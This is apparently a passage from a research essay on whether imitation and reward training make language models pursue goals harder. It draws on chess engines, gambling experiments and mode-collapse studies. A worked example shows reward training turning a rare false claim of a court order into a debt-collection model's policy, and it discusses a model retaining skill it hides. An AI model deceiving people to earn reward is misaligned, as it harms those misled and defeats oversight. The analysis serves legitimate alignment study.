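In skill selection, the imitator benefits because people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 10% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each averages 50% across the two subjects. If each writes 90% of the available text on their own subject, an exact copy of the combined text will be right 82% of the time on each subject (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

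This works at temperature 1 and requires no imitation error. The proof that an exact copy cannot transcend does not apply, because the two experts are no longer equally likely to answer each question. In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

In skill generalisation, the imitator answers questions that none of its sources could answer alone. For example, one person may know which town someone was born in, and another may know which country that town is in. Abreu and colleagues gave a larger, billion-parameter model questions that required two facts from different experts. It answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple rule based on which words tend to occur together. More varied wording in the training data raised this to 37%, and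 letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%.

Both routes make the imitator more knowledgeable, which can make it more effective. An imitator that combined one clerk's grasp of debt law with another's bookkeeping skill would probably recover more money than either clerk, but neither route gives it a reason to seek anything other than payment.

### Chess engines that keep human mistakes

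Some developers want to preserve human mistakes, for example to build opponents and tutors that play as people do. Weakening a strong chess program does not achieve this. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish with limits on how far ahead they could search. The strongest versions were the best at predicting the moves of players at almost all levels, including weak ones.

They therefore built Maia, a set of nine networks that each learned from human games in a different rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Each network predicted moves best for players near its own band. But Maia does not reproduce all of those players' mistakes. Maia's developers say in Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each network plays above the level it learned from, because it is meant to make the average move of players at that level. They compare playing against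 the weakest version to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players".

The usual measure for scoring these engines, move-matching accuracy, encourages this. It measures how often the engine's top choice is the move the person played. In the position where people play the best move 40% of the time and each of three blunders 20% of the time, an engine that always plays the most common move makes none of the blunders and matches people 40% of the time. An exact copy that varied its moves as people do would match them only 28% of the time (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²).

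Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, criticise move-matching accuracy for penalising natural human variation. They instead compare the overall distribution of a player's moves with the engine's. In a test on 16 chess champions, they added a search step to an engine adapted to each player. Move-matching accuracy fell from 45.5% to 26.3%, but the engine's distribution became closer to the champions', with divergence falling from 0.141 to 0.101 (zero means no difference). They caution that the search may partly have smoothed the distribution rather than captured anyone's style.

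Later engines match more human moves. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a single network that was trained on 169 million games and takes the players' ratings as an input. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that Maia-3 reaches 57.1% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 55.9% for Allie, the previous best engine. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves, and *UniMaia* (2026) steers a human-like engine with written prompts. However, Monroe and colleagues excluded from the training data all moves made after a player's clock fell below 30 seconds, because time pressure makes play noisier, so the engine never learns some of the mistakes people make.

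Mistakes that most players share are more likely to remain after the noise is removed. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that Maia, like human players, favours captures and checks over quieter moves. One would expect this from a vote among people with the same bias.

### The same aim, pursued harder

Removing noise makes an imitator pursue the demonstrators' aims harder. The mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, and its copy at T = 0.5 does so 94% of the time. The goal-directedness score for seeking cheese rises from 0.19 to 0.47 nats, while the score for seeking the left side stays at zero. The chess results are more convincing than this arithmetic because an opponent keeps blocking the player's route to a win. The network trained on the weakest players gained 500 rating points, which required it to cope with such obstacles better than its demonstrators did.

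A very low temperature can produce behaviour that looks like a new aim. Suppose the mouse goes left 51% of the time when there is no cheese in sight. At T = 0.001 the copy would always go left, and an observer who had not noticed the mouse's slight preference might conclude that the copy had acquired a goal. Blocking the copy's path with a wall would help show whether it had an aim or a habit. Either way, the copy got the tendency from the mouse. Temperature never changes which of two actions is more likely, so it cannot by itself make the imitator favour an action that the demonstrators did not already favour in that situation. But a low temperature can lead the imitator through a series of common choices into a situation that people rarely reach, where its predictions may be poor.

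### Noise as a restraint

People also hesitate, get tired and give up, which limits how hard they push others. The chess experiments do not test what happens when an imitator loses these limits, so the following is an argument rather than a finding.

Suppose the clerk chases an unpaid invoice every week but has a 10% chance each week of giving up. After 20 weeks, the clerk will still be chasing 12% of the invoices that are still unpaid. A copy at T = 0.5 will still be chasing 78% of them, and a copy at T = 0.1 will give up about once in 3.5 billion weeks. Both copies have the clerk's aim and methods, but they are much worse for a client who cannot pay.

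The best reply is that a low temperature also strengthens any restraint that people usually show. If clerks almost never ring clients at midnight, the copy will effectively never do so. Real clerks also become more likely to give up as time passes. If a clerk still chasing a debt in the thirteenth week is more likely than not to drop it that week, a copy that knows how long the case has lasted will almost certainly drop it then.

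The restraints most at risk are therefore those that only a minority of people show, or that people show only occasionally. Refusing an order may be one. If one clerk in five would refuse to send a threatening letter, an office of 100 clerks would have about 20 objectors, who might persuade the others or complain to someone outside. A copy of these clerks at T = 0.1 would refuse about once in a million times, so an office of 100 copies would almost certainly have no objectors.

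Some restraints may be missing from the training data. A letter does not show how long its writer put off sending it, so an imitator that learns only from letters cannot learn the delay. Developers can train for hesitation if someone has recorded it. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports, for example, that the chess model Allie also predicts how long players think before they move.

Lack of skill is also a restraint, and some evidence suggests that an imitator can easily lose that restraint. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. Probes were trained to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the network's internal activity. They were about 96% accurate on average, whatever the rating. The network therefore still contained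 information about the threat when it was imitating a weak player who had missed it.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's final layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still rose to 80.0% when they trained the layer only on activity from the highest rating setting. They trained a separate layer for each concept, and these layers mostly did worse than the original on positions that involved other concepts, so the network did not become a better player in general. Still, the results suggest that an imitator can copy a weak player's mistakes while retaining much of the information needed to avoid them, so that a small change is enough to remove the weakness. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models imitate less skilled people in the same way.

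## Systematic bias towards rational choice

Lowering the temperature makes an imitator more consistent but doesn't change how it ranks the options. An imitator can also get the ranking itself wrong, always in the same direction. Language models often err towards rational choice. When they predict what people will do, or answer in their place, they tend to portray people as calculating better and wavering less than they really do. Whether this makes the imitator pursue the same goals harder, pursue different goals, or do neither depends on the specific error.

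### The noisy-choice model

Psychologists and economists often describe human decisions with a noisy-choice model:

P(a) = exp(b·u(a)) / Σ exp(b·u(a′))

MacDermott and colleagues use this formula for goal-seekers, where u(a) is what action a is worth to the person and b is how strictly the person follows that value. If one option is worth 10 and another 8, a person with b = 0.5 takes the better one 73% of the time, and a person with b = 2 takes it 98% of the time. Sampling at temperature T replaces b with b/T, so sampling at T = 0.25 has the same effect as raising b from 0.5 to 2.

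Suppose a clerk can chase a debt with a polite call or a threatening letter. The money the call brings in is worth 10 to the clerk, and the money the letter brings in is worth 12. But the clerk dislikes sending threats, which lowers the letter's value by 4, to 8. Three copies of this clerk each make a different kind of error.

| | b | Value of call | Value of letter | Chance of call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
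| Clerk | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 73% |
| Copy with b too high | 2 | 10 | 8 | 98% |
| Copy without the dislike of threats | 0.5 | 10 | 12 | 27% |
| Copy that is too courteous | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 73% |

The copy with the high b pursues the clerk's aims harder, including the aim of not threatening people. The copy without the dislike of threats has only some of the clerk's aims, so its overall aim is different. It wants the money and doesn't care how the client feels. The courteous copy makes the same decisions as the clerk and adds a few pleasantries. This is a bias of style and involves no aim unless the copy is courteous in order to achieve something. An experimenter could check by giving it a client whom courtesy annoys. The copy would change its tone if it wanted to please the client, but not if its courtesy were only a habit.

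Raising b never changes which option is the most common, but a wrong u can. Experimenters can use this to tell a raised b from a wrong u, but they need more than one choice. The formula contains only the product of b and u, so a person who takes the better option 98% of the time could have b = 2 and values that differ by 2, or b = 0.5 and values that differ by 8.

When outcomes are uncertain, u, the value of an action, depends on how likely the person thinks each outcome is and how much they want it. If a copy wants exactly what the clerk wants but corrects the clerk's mistaken beliefs about which clients will pay, its u is wrong as an imitation, but it serves the clerk's ends better. Like a high b, this makes the copy pursue those ends harder, though it does so through more accurate beliefs. An error in u gives the copy a different aim only if it is an error about what people want.

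### Predicting people who gamble

Gambles are a convenient test because they have an obvious rational benchmark, expected value. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so an 80% chance of $10 has an expected value of $8. People depart from this benchmark in regular ways; for example, the same person will often buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

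*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 problems that each offer a choice between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. The paper used only the 9,831 problems that stated the probabilities and gave participants feedback. The models had three tasks: to predict one participant's choice, to predict what share of participants would choose each gamble, and to simulate a participant by choosing for themselves. They either answered at once or reasoned step by step first. On the first task, their predictions correlated as follows with people's actual choices and with the rule of always taking the higher expected value.

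| | People, answering at once | People, after reasoning | Expected value, answering at once | Expected value, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.58 | – | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

Every model that reasoned first predicted that people would choose more rationally than the real participants did, whose choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. Stronger models mostly exaggerated people's rationality more. The other two tasks gave similar results. When GPT-4o simulated a participant after reasoning, its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with expected value. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, and these predictions were closer to the human data than its predictions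 for humans were.

Some of this is due to b. In a trial on 1,000 decisions, models that reasoned first gave the same answer each time they were given the same decision, even at a temperature of 0.7, whereas a group of people would have split. When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned, its correlation with people rose slightly, but its squared error also rose, from 0.137 to 0.160. One would expect this of a predictor that roughly identifies the options people prefer but is too confident in its predictions.

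GPT-4o's predictions still matched people's choices better than the expected-value rule did (0.61 against 0.48), so where the model departed from the rule, it must have tended to depart as people do.

When GPT-4-Turbo answered at once, it made a stranger error. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 models of human decision-making to its answers, and the best fit was a mixture in which it sometimes took the probabilities at face value and sometimes ignored them. Anyone who ignores probabilities will prefer a 10% chance of $100 to a certain $20, because the average of $100 and $0 is $50. A failure to use part of the question seems to explain such choices better than a love of long shots, which an observer who fitted u to them might infer.

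Liu and colleagues then tested the reverse problem, inferring what people like from what they choose. In an older experiment, participants saw 47 choices that someone had made between bags of sweets, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Taking that sweet instead of two others is better evidence than taking it instead of one. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes the chooser is rational apart from some noise. GPT-4o's rankings, after reasoning, correlated at 0.97 with people's, or 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets. So people also overestimate each other's rationality, and the language models share this mistake.

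The error is hard to notice because a simulated person who is too rational will look right to a judge who expects people to be rational. This is a modest real case supporting Yudkowsky's doubt that a human judge's inability to tell a copy from a person offers much protection. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may therefore teach a model how people expect each other to behave rather than how they actually behave.

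### What newer models choose

These models date from 2024 or before. In Boston University's *CDS Assistant Professor Joshua Peterson Merges AI and Behavioral Science*, Peterson, who worked on the study, warns that better models may not solve the problem, because the larger models and those that reasoned more explicitly predicted even more rational behaviour from people. Most newer experiments instead have models choose between gambles without telling them to predict or imitate anyone, so the results show how an assistant behaves by default.

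*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 American participants and with an imaginary agent that always maximises its expected payoff. The leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with that agent, while conversational models stayed below 0.5. The human participants had a correlation of 0.14 with it, which is low partly because the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, chosen to bring out human departures from the benchmark. No leading model had a correlation above 0.42 with people.

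The conversational models were not much like people either. Their choices changed with the order of the options and with whether the same payoffs were described as gains or losses, and the gain or loss wording affected them more than it affected the participants. Ge and colleagues could compare versions of the same system among open models, and there training for mathematical reasoning seemed to explain the difference between conversational and reasoning models. Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model in its ordinary version and like a reasoning model in its mathematical one.

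When the experimenters replaced the stated odds with a list of past payoffs, all the leading models made choices less like a maximiser's and more like people's. The change was large for the conversational models, which suggests that much of their apparent rationality depended on being given numbers ready for a calculation.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating b from u in *Sparks of Rationality*. They gave Qwen3-4B, with reasoning switched on, many choices between a certain sum and a gamble, and fitted its sensitivity to differences in value separately from its valuation of money. The model's choices switched sharply at the point where the gamble became the better bet, which means a high b. Its u also differed from people's, because it valued each extra dollar about equally, weighted outcomes almost exactly by their stated probabilities and gave losses little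 extra weight. But it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, which maximising expected value would not explain.

Nine models tested in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) also largely followed expected value, but most of them took a gamble on only 11% to 38% of trials when it had the same expected value as a certain sum. The estimated weight on losses relative to gains ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means that both count equally.

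On a behavioural account, a model that copies people but lacks their loss aversion has lost an aim without gaining one. It still seeks money, as people do, but no longer avoids losses for their own sake, just as the clerk's copy no longer avoids sending threats. One could argue that loss aversion is a mistake and the model is just better at getting money, or that people really do hate losing things and a model without this feeling has a different aim. The behavioural account applies whichever view is right.

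These preferences are also easy to replace. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to feel mild fear, it stopped gambling altogether, however good the odds. People who feel afraid become more cautious, but they do not usually refuse every bet. If a sentence in the prompt can replace a model's u, a u fitted without that sentence is weak evidence of an aim that the model keeps across situations.

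### Twenty-six million human responses

Gambles cover a small part of human behaviour. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) presents a much broader test. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments on topics including memory, learning, moral judgement, language and economic games. Each record is a transcript of one participant's whole session, with the instructions and every response, including mistakes. In one experiment, participants had to say whether strings of letters were English words, and one participant said "seaplane" was not.

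Binz and colleagues used the logarithmic penalty from behaviour cloning to score the probability that a language model gives to each response the participant made, given everything earlier in the session. They compared Qwen, Llama and Olmo base models, which have learned only to predict text, with post-trained versions. Post-training is the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model.

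Post-trained models predicted people worse than base models in almost every direct comparison. Binz and colleagues measure the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual scores. The average gap was small, at 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. For instruction-following models, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people.

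Raising b would by itself worsen a model's score, but it would not change the model's top prediction. If the clerk calls 73% of the time and the copy with b = 2 predicts a call with 98% confidence, its average penalty is 1.09 nats, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each option a 50% chance. Its top prediction would still be right 73% of the time, the highest rate possible. Binz and colleagues therefore counted how often each model's top prediction matched the participant's choice, in experiments with a fixed set of options. Post-trained models did worse on this count as well, so post-training must have changed their top predictions and not only raised b.

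The experiment measures how far a model's behaviour is from people's, but not the direction of the difference. The gap appeared in every field but was largest in reasoning and in the psychology of language. For reasoning, Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's shortcuts and biases, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them, which would be a bias towards rational choice. But the language experiments include free word association and judgements of grammar, and a model that produces unusual associations is not pursuing a goal more strongly than people do. Some unknown part of the gap is therefore closer to a bias of style.

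Telling the models details about the participant, such as age, nationality, education and diagnoses, barely changed the scores (by between −0.02 and 0.02).

Post-training doesn't have to have this effect, and it can bring a model closer to people if it trains the model on what people did. An earlier project trained a Llama model further on human responses from Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of the dataset. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted people better on experiments that were not in its training data, with an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10).

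These results count against one of Liu and colleagues' explanations, that models learn from edited text, where writers have already removed their mistakes. Base models learn from such text too, yet they predict better than assistants do. They may still be somewhat biased towards rationality, since they could outperform assistants without being accurate. But most of the evidence for a growing bias concerns training that no longer aims at imitation, so an imitator trained purely by cloning may be much less biased.

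### Human preferences and better beliefs

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research study, seems at first to contradict this. Bini, Cong and colleagues gave 12 models 16 questions from classic psychology experiments and collected 100 answers to each question from each model. Six questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to gains and losses, and ten concerned beliefs, such as whether small samples are reliable. They classed each answer as rational, as the irrational answer that most people give, or as neither.

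One of the preference questions comes in two versions. In the first, you are given $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, you are given $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same final sums, but most people take the certain option in the first and the gamble in the second.

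Larger or newer models gave more human-like answers to the preference questions and more rational answers to the belief questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, while Claude 3 Opus did so for four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did so for all ten.

In the noisy-choice model, an imitator that shared people's preferences, including their dislike of losses, but was mistaken less often about how to satisfy them would be a clear case of harder pursuit.

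However, there are reasons to doubt the claim about preferences. The models tested are old (the newest were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3), and the questions are famous. A model trained on descriptions of an experiment can reproduce its result without having the preference. This is less of a problem for Choices13k and for the three pairs that Ge and colleagues designed to resemble classic problems without duplicating them, and there the models' choices are closer to expected value. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback made the preferences more human, but they tested no base models. When Binz and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions, the post-trained versions were less human-like.

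The improvement in beliefs also had limits. In another task, models saw a chart of a randomly moving quantity and forecast its next values. People usually overestimate how much each value carries over into the next. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly avoided this mistake when forecasting one step ahead, but made it when forecasting five steps ahead.

### Games with a history

Unlike someone choosing a gamble, a player in a repeated game affects other people and can punish, bluff or build a reputation. These are among the more purposeful things that people do. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested whether models could predict such behaviour. They compared the probabilities that 120 pairs of base and post-trained models gave to 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, price negotiation, persuasion games and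 two repeated games of cooperation. In the persuasion game, for instance, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product, and the buyer decides over 20 rounds how far to trust the seller.

The base model's predictions correlated better with the human decisions in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. The result held when both models received the same prompt and when the prompt described the player as selfish or emotional.

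But the post-trained models predicted better in simpler settings. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once, and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Even in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, they won more first-round comparisons than the base models did, but the base models won nearly all comparisons from the second round onwards.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves predictions towards what people ought to do. This makes predictions more accurate when people behave roughly as they ought to, and less accurate once people have a history to react to. For the single-round games, they tested this by comparing choices with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The correlation with the equilibrium was 0.62 for human choices, and averaged 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models.

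The lottery result may seem to conflict with Psych-201, where post-trained models did worse in every field, but part of the difference could come from the scoring. Shapira and colleagues used correlation, which is hardly affected by overconfidence, whereas Binz and colleagues used a logarithmic penalty, which rises sharply when a model is overconfident.

In the repeated games, an imitator that underestimates retaliation and bluffing is wrong about u, because it leaves out something that people who retaliate want. But if it also retaliated and bluffed less than people do, it would be *less* inclined than they are to pursue some of their more dangerous aims. These experiments tested only prediction, and a system can predict revenge without taking it. Still, they suggest that a step towards approved or rational behaviour is not always a step towards pursuing goals harder.

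### Respondents who know too much

Market researchers and social scientists have started to use language models in place of survey participants. Some build "digital twins", models given a lot of information about one real person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins of participants who had each answered more than 500 questions. People and their twins answered the same questions in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes.

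The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was 0.20. On a scale where 1 means perfect accuracy, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no personal information and 0.629 for random answers. Most of these results came from GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but neither did better overall. Centaur's success on laboratory experiments did not carry over. Twins built on it did worse, perhaps because it is based on an older Llama model.

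One distortion they describe is "hyper-rationality". The twins tended to know the answer to every question that had a correct one, and they had better intuition for numbers than their human counterparts. They also did not show the attraction and compromise effects, in which adding another option changes people's preference between the original ones. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) likewise lists excessive accuracy among the known faults of simulated participants.

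The twins did reproduce some human irrationality when the experiment was famous. People tend to stick with a preselected option, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a well-known published experiment but not at all in a new one. This supports the suspicion about the classic questions in Bini and colleagues' study.

In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's. People's answers vary partly because people want different things, so the lower variation doesn't necessarily mean a high b. The twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented, which suggests the model gave everyone much the same u. The twins also gave more trusting and socially desirable answers than people did. Like the courteous clerk, a model can habitually give agreeable answers without trying to bring anything about.

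Of these results, the closest to goal-seeking over time is that the twins were more likely than people to report choosing what to watch or read online in order to influence later recommendations. This is a sort of plan, since it accepts a drawback now for a benefit later, but the twins only said that they would do it.

### From gambles to plans

The experiments on gambles don't support the conclusion that a model that maximises expected value will also plan to achieve goals. Each problem states the payoffs and probabilities, so a model can find the better option with a few multiplications. Its choice doesn't affect the next problem, there are no obstacles to overcome, and it doesn't need to predict which later actions would follow from the present one.

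How far ahead a system looks is separate from how strictly it follows its values, and a high b can even work against long-range planning. Suppose one option pays 10 and ends the game, while another pays 8 and leads to a further payment of 10, for a total of 18. A chooser that looks only at the first payment will take the second option 27% of the time at b = 0.5 and 2% of the time at b = 2.

Human-like behaviour on a gamble also does not establish a human-like process. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) examines this with the St Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected value is infinite, but people will pay only a small sum to play. A model might offer a small sum because it weighs risks as people do, or because its training data includes reports that people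 offer small sums. The proposed check is to change the game's structure and see whether the model's bids still make sense.

Several kinds of evidence would connect rational choice to goal-directed behaviour. The same u should predict a model's decisions in gambles, negotiations and long tasks, and irrelevant changes of wording should not alter it. Qwen3-4B's response to a fearful prompt suggests that this is not yet true, at least of small models. A model should also give up a smaller reward now for a larger one later, without the prompt spelling out the calculation, and find another route to its goal when an experimenter blocks the first.

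The most direct test would compare versions of the same model that differ only in training. Researchers could estimate b from the gambles for a base model, a conversational model and a reasoning model, and then give all three a long task with obstacles, such as Everitt and colleagues' block-building task. If the versions with a higher b also used more of their ability on the long task, a bias towards rational choice would be a warning sign that a model pursues goals harder. To show that a model had a new aim, researchers would instead need to see it keep working towards an outcome that neither the instructions nor the people it learned from gave it reason to seek.

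## Mode collapse and reward training

Much of the evidence for a growing bias towards rational choice came from post-trained models. During a large part of post-training, developers reward a model for its results rather than for matching what people did. Models' outputs are often less varied afterwards. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, after "mode", the statistical term for a peak in a distribution.

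"Mode collapse" can refer to two different processes. In the first, an imitator drops rare options because it never learned them properly, or gets stuck repeating a phrase. If the imitation clerk never waits another week, although real clerks do so 10% of the time, some clients will get a reminder too soon, but the option wasn't lost because of its consequences. In the second, a training program tries out the model's options, scores the results and makes the high-scoring options more likely. The output may be just as monotonous, but the remaining options were kept because of their consequences, which is one way a model can acquire a goal.

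### The two directions of KL

Behaviour cloning lowers the forward KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q), from the person's distribution over actions, p, to the imitator's, q. The reverse KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p), averages over the imitator's actions instead of the person's. The usual rule of thumb is that an imitator trained to minimise the forward divergence covers everything people do, while one trained to minimise the reverse divergence concentrates on a few of those actions.

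Suppose an obstacle two metres wide lies in the middle of a broad road. Half of the drivers pass two metres to the left of its centre and half two metres to the right, give or take 30 centimetres. The imitator can represent its position on the road only as a single bell curve. The curve with the lowest forward KL divergence has to cover both groups, so it is centred on the obstacle, with a standard deviation of about two metres. An imitator that steers by this curve will hit the obstacle 38% of the time, although none of the drivers hit it. The curve with the lowest reverse KL divergence is centred on one of the two groups. An imitator that steers by that curve passes safely but doesn't reproduce the other group's behaviour.

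*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that this contrast depends on restricting the imitator to one bell curve. A more flexible imitator could represent both groups, and both divergences would then reach their minimum of zero for an exact copy. Language models are very flexible, so the direction of the KL divergence doesn't by itself explain why they lose variety.

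### Measuring lost variety

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models' answers vary. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, picked 100, and had each model answer each request 50 times. They tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. They used software to score how similar in meaning each pair of answers was, with 1 as the highest score. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models gave identical mottos when asked for one for a social media page about success and wealth.

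These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, but they are a poor baseline because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and usually a length and tone. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

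Neither study has a human baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. This could be mode collapse or accurate imitation of people, who have compared time to a river since antiquity. We can't tell how much of it is imitation error without knowing what people would answer. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

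The digital twins' answers varied less than those of the people they represented. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that models told to choose evenly among several options picked the same one in more than 94% of calls. The 2026 paper traces this to post-training. For some requests, the model favoured one option so strongly that no available temperature setting could have evened out the choice.

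A model can lose variety before reward training begins. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored the variety of poems written by one model, Tulu-3, at different stages of its training. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and to 10.8% after training on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The larger fall therefore came from imitation. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency towards collapse. Depending on the model and the data, a model can also be more varied than its target, and fine-tuning can correct either mismatch.

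Much of the variety also survives inside the model. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a method of asking a model for several answers and a probability for each. With this method, the variety of Tulu-3's poems stayed at about 30% after preference training. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for American states this way, its probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. When asked for one state at a time, models kept naming California and Texas. So at least part of the collapse is in which answer a model gives when it has to give one, and the model still has information about the others.

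### Reward with a penalty for straying

Developers usually start reward training from an imitator and penalise the model for moving away from it. Let p0(y) be the probability that the imitator gives answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and B the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the probabilities p that maximise

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − B · KL(p ‖ p0)

The penalty averages over what the new model does, so it is a reverse KL divergence. To find the best p, we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

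J(p) = −B Σ p(y) log { p(y) / [p0(y) exp(r(y)/B)] }

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, but it doesn't add up to one. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives

p*(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/B) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(y′) exp(r(y′)/B)

and the objective becomes

J(p) = B log Z − B · KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the optimum. Each probability in p* is the imitator's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

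Suppose the clerk now has to write to a client who has ignored earlier letters. The imitator sends a polite reminder with probability 0.70, offers payment by instalments with probability 0.29, and falsely claims that a court has ordered payment with probability 0.01. No real clerk has ever made that false claim, and the clerks send the other two letters in the same proportion as the imitator. The KL divergence from the clerks to the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator is a very good copy. The developers now give the imitator a reward of 1 if the client pays within a week and 0 otherwise. This client will pay within a week only if the letter makes the false claim.

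| Penalty strength B | Probability of the false claim | KL divergence from the imitator (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 1% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.56 |

Reward training has turned an error that the imitator almost never made into the model's policy. Even if the model makes the false claim every time, the divergence can't exceed 4.61 nats, the logarithm of 100, because the imitator already made the claim in 1 of every 100 letters. Low-temperature sampling would instead make the false claim rarer, cutting it from 1% to about 0.02% at T = 0.5.

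The formula applies equally to good answers. If the third letter had been an honest one that only the best clerk in a hundred would think of, reward training would have brought every letter up to that clerk's standard. But a program can only reward letters that the model produces. At a probability of 1%, the model will soon produce the third letter, but at one in a billion it probably never would, even if p* gave that letter nearly all the probability.

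*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse, since every answer the imitator could give keeps some probability. That is true, but the probability may be very small. At B = 0.1, the two honest letters together have a probability of 0.4%.

### Why rewarded answers crowd out the rest

GX-Chen and colleagues studied the optimum by comparing two answers at a time, which makes Z cancel out:

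log [p*(a) / p*(b)] = log [p0(a) / p0(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)] / B

If the imitator finds two answers equally likely, a small difference in reward is enough to eliminate the worse one. With B at 0.001, which they give as a common value, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If the two answers earn the same reward, the second term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the imitator, whatever the value of B, so the rarer answer stays rarer.

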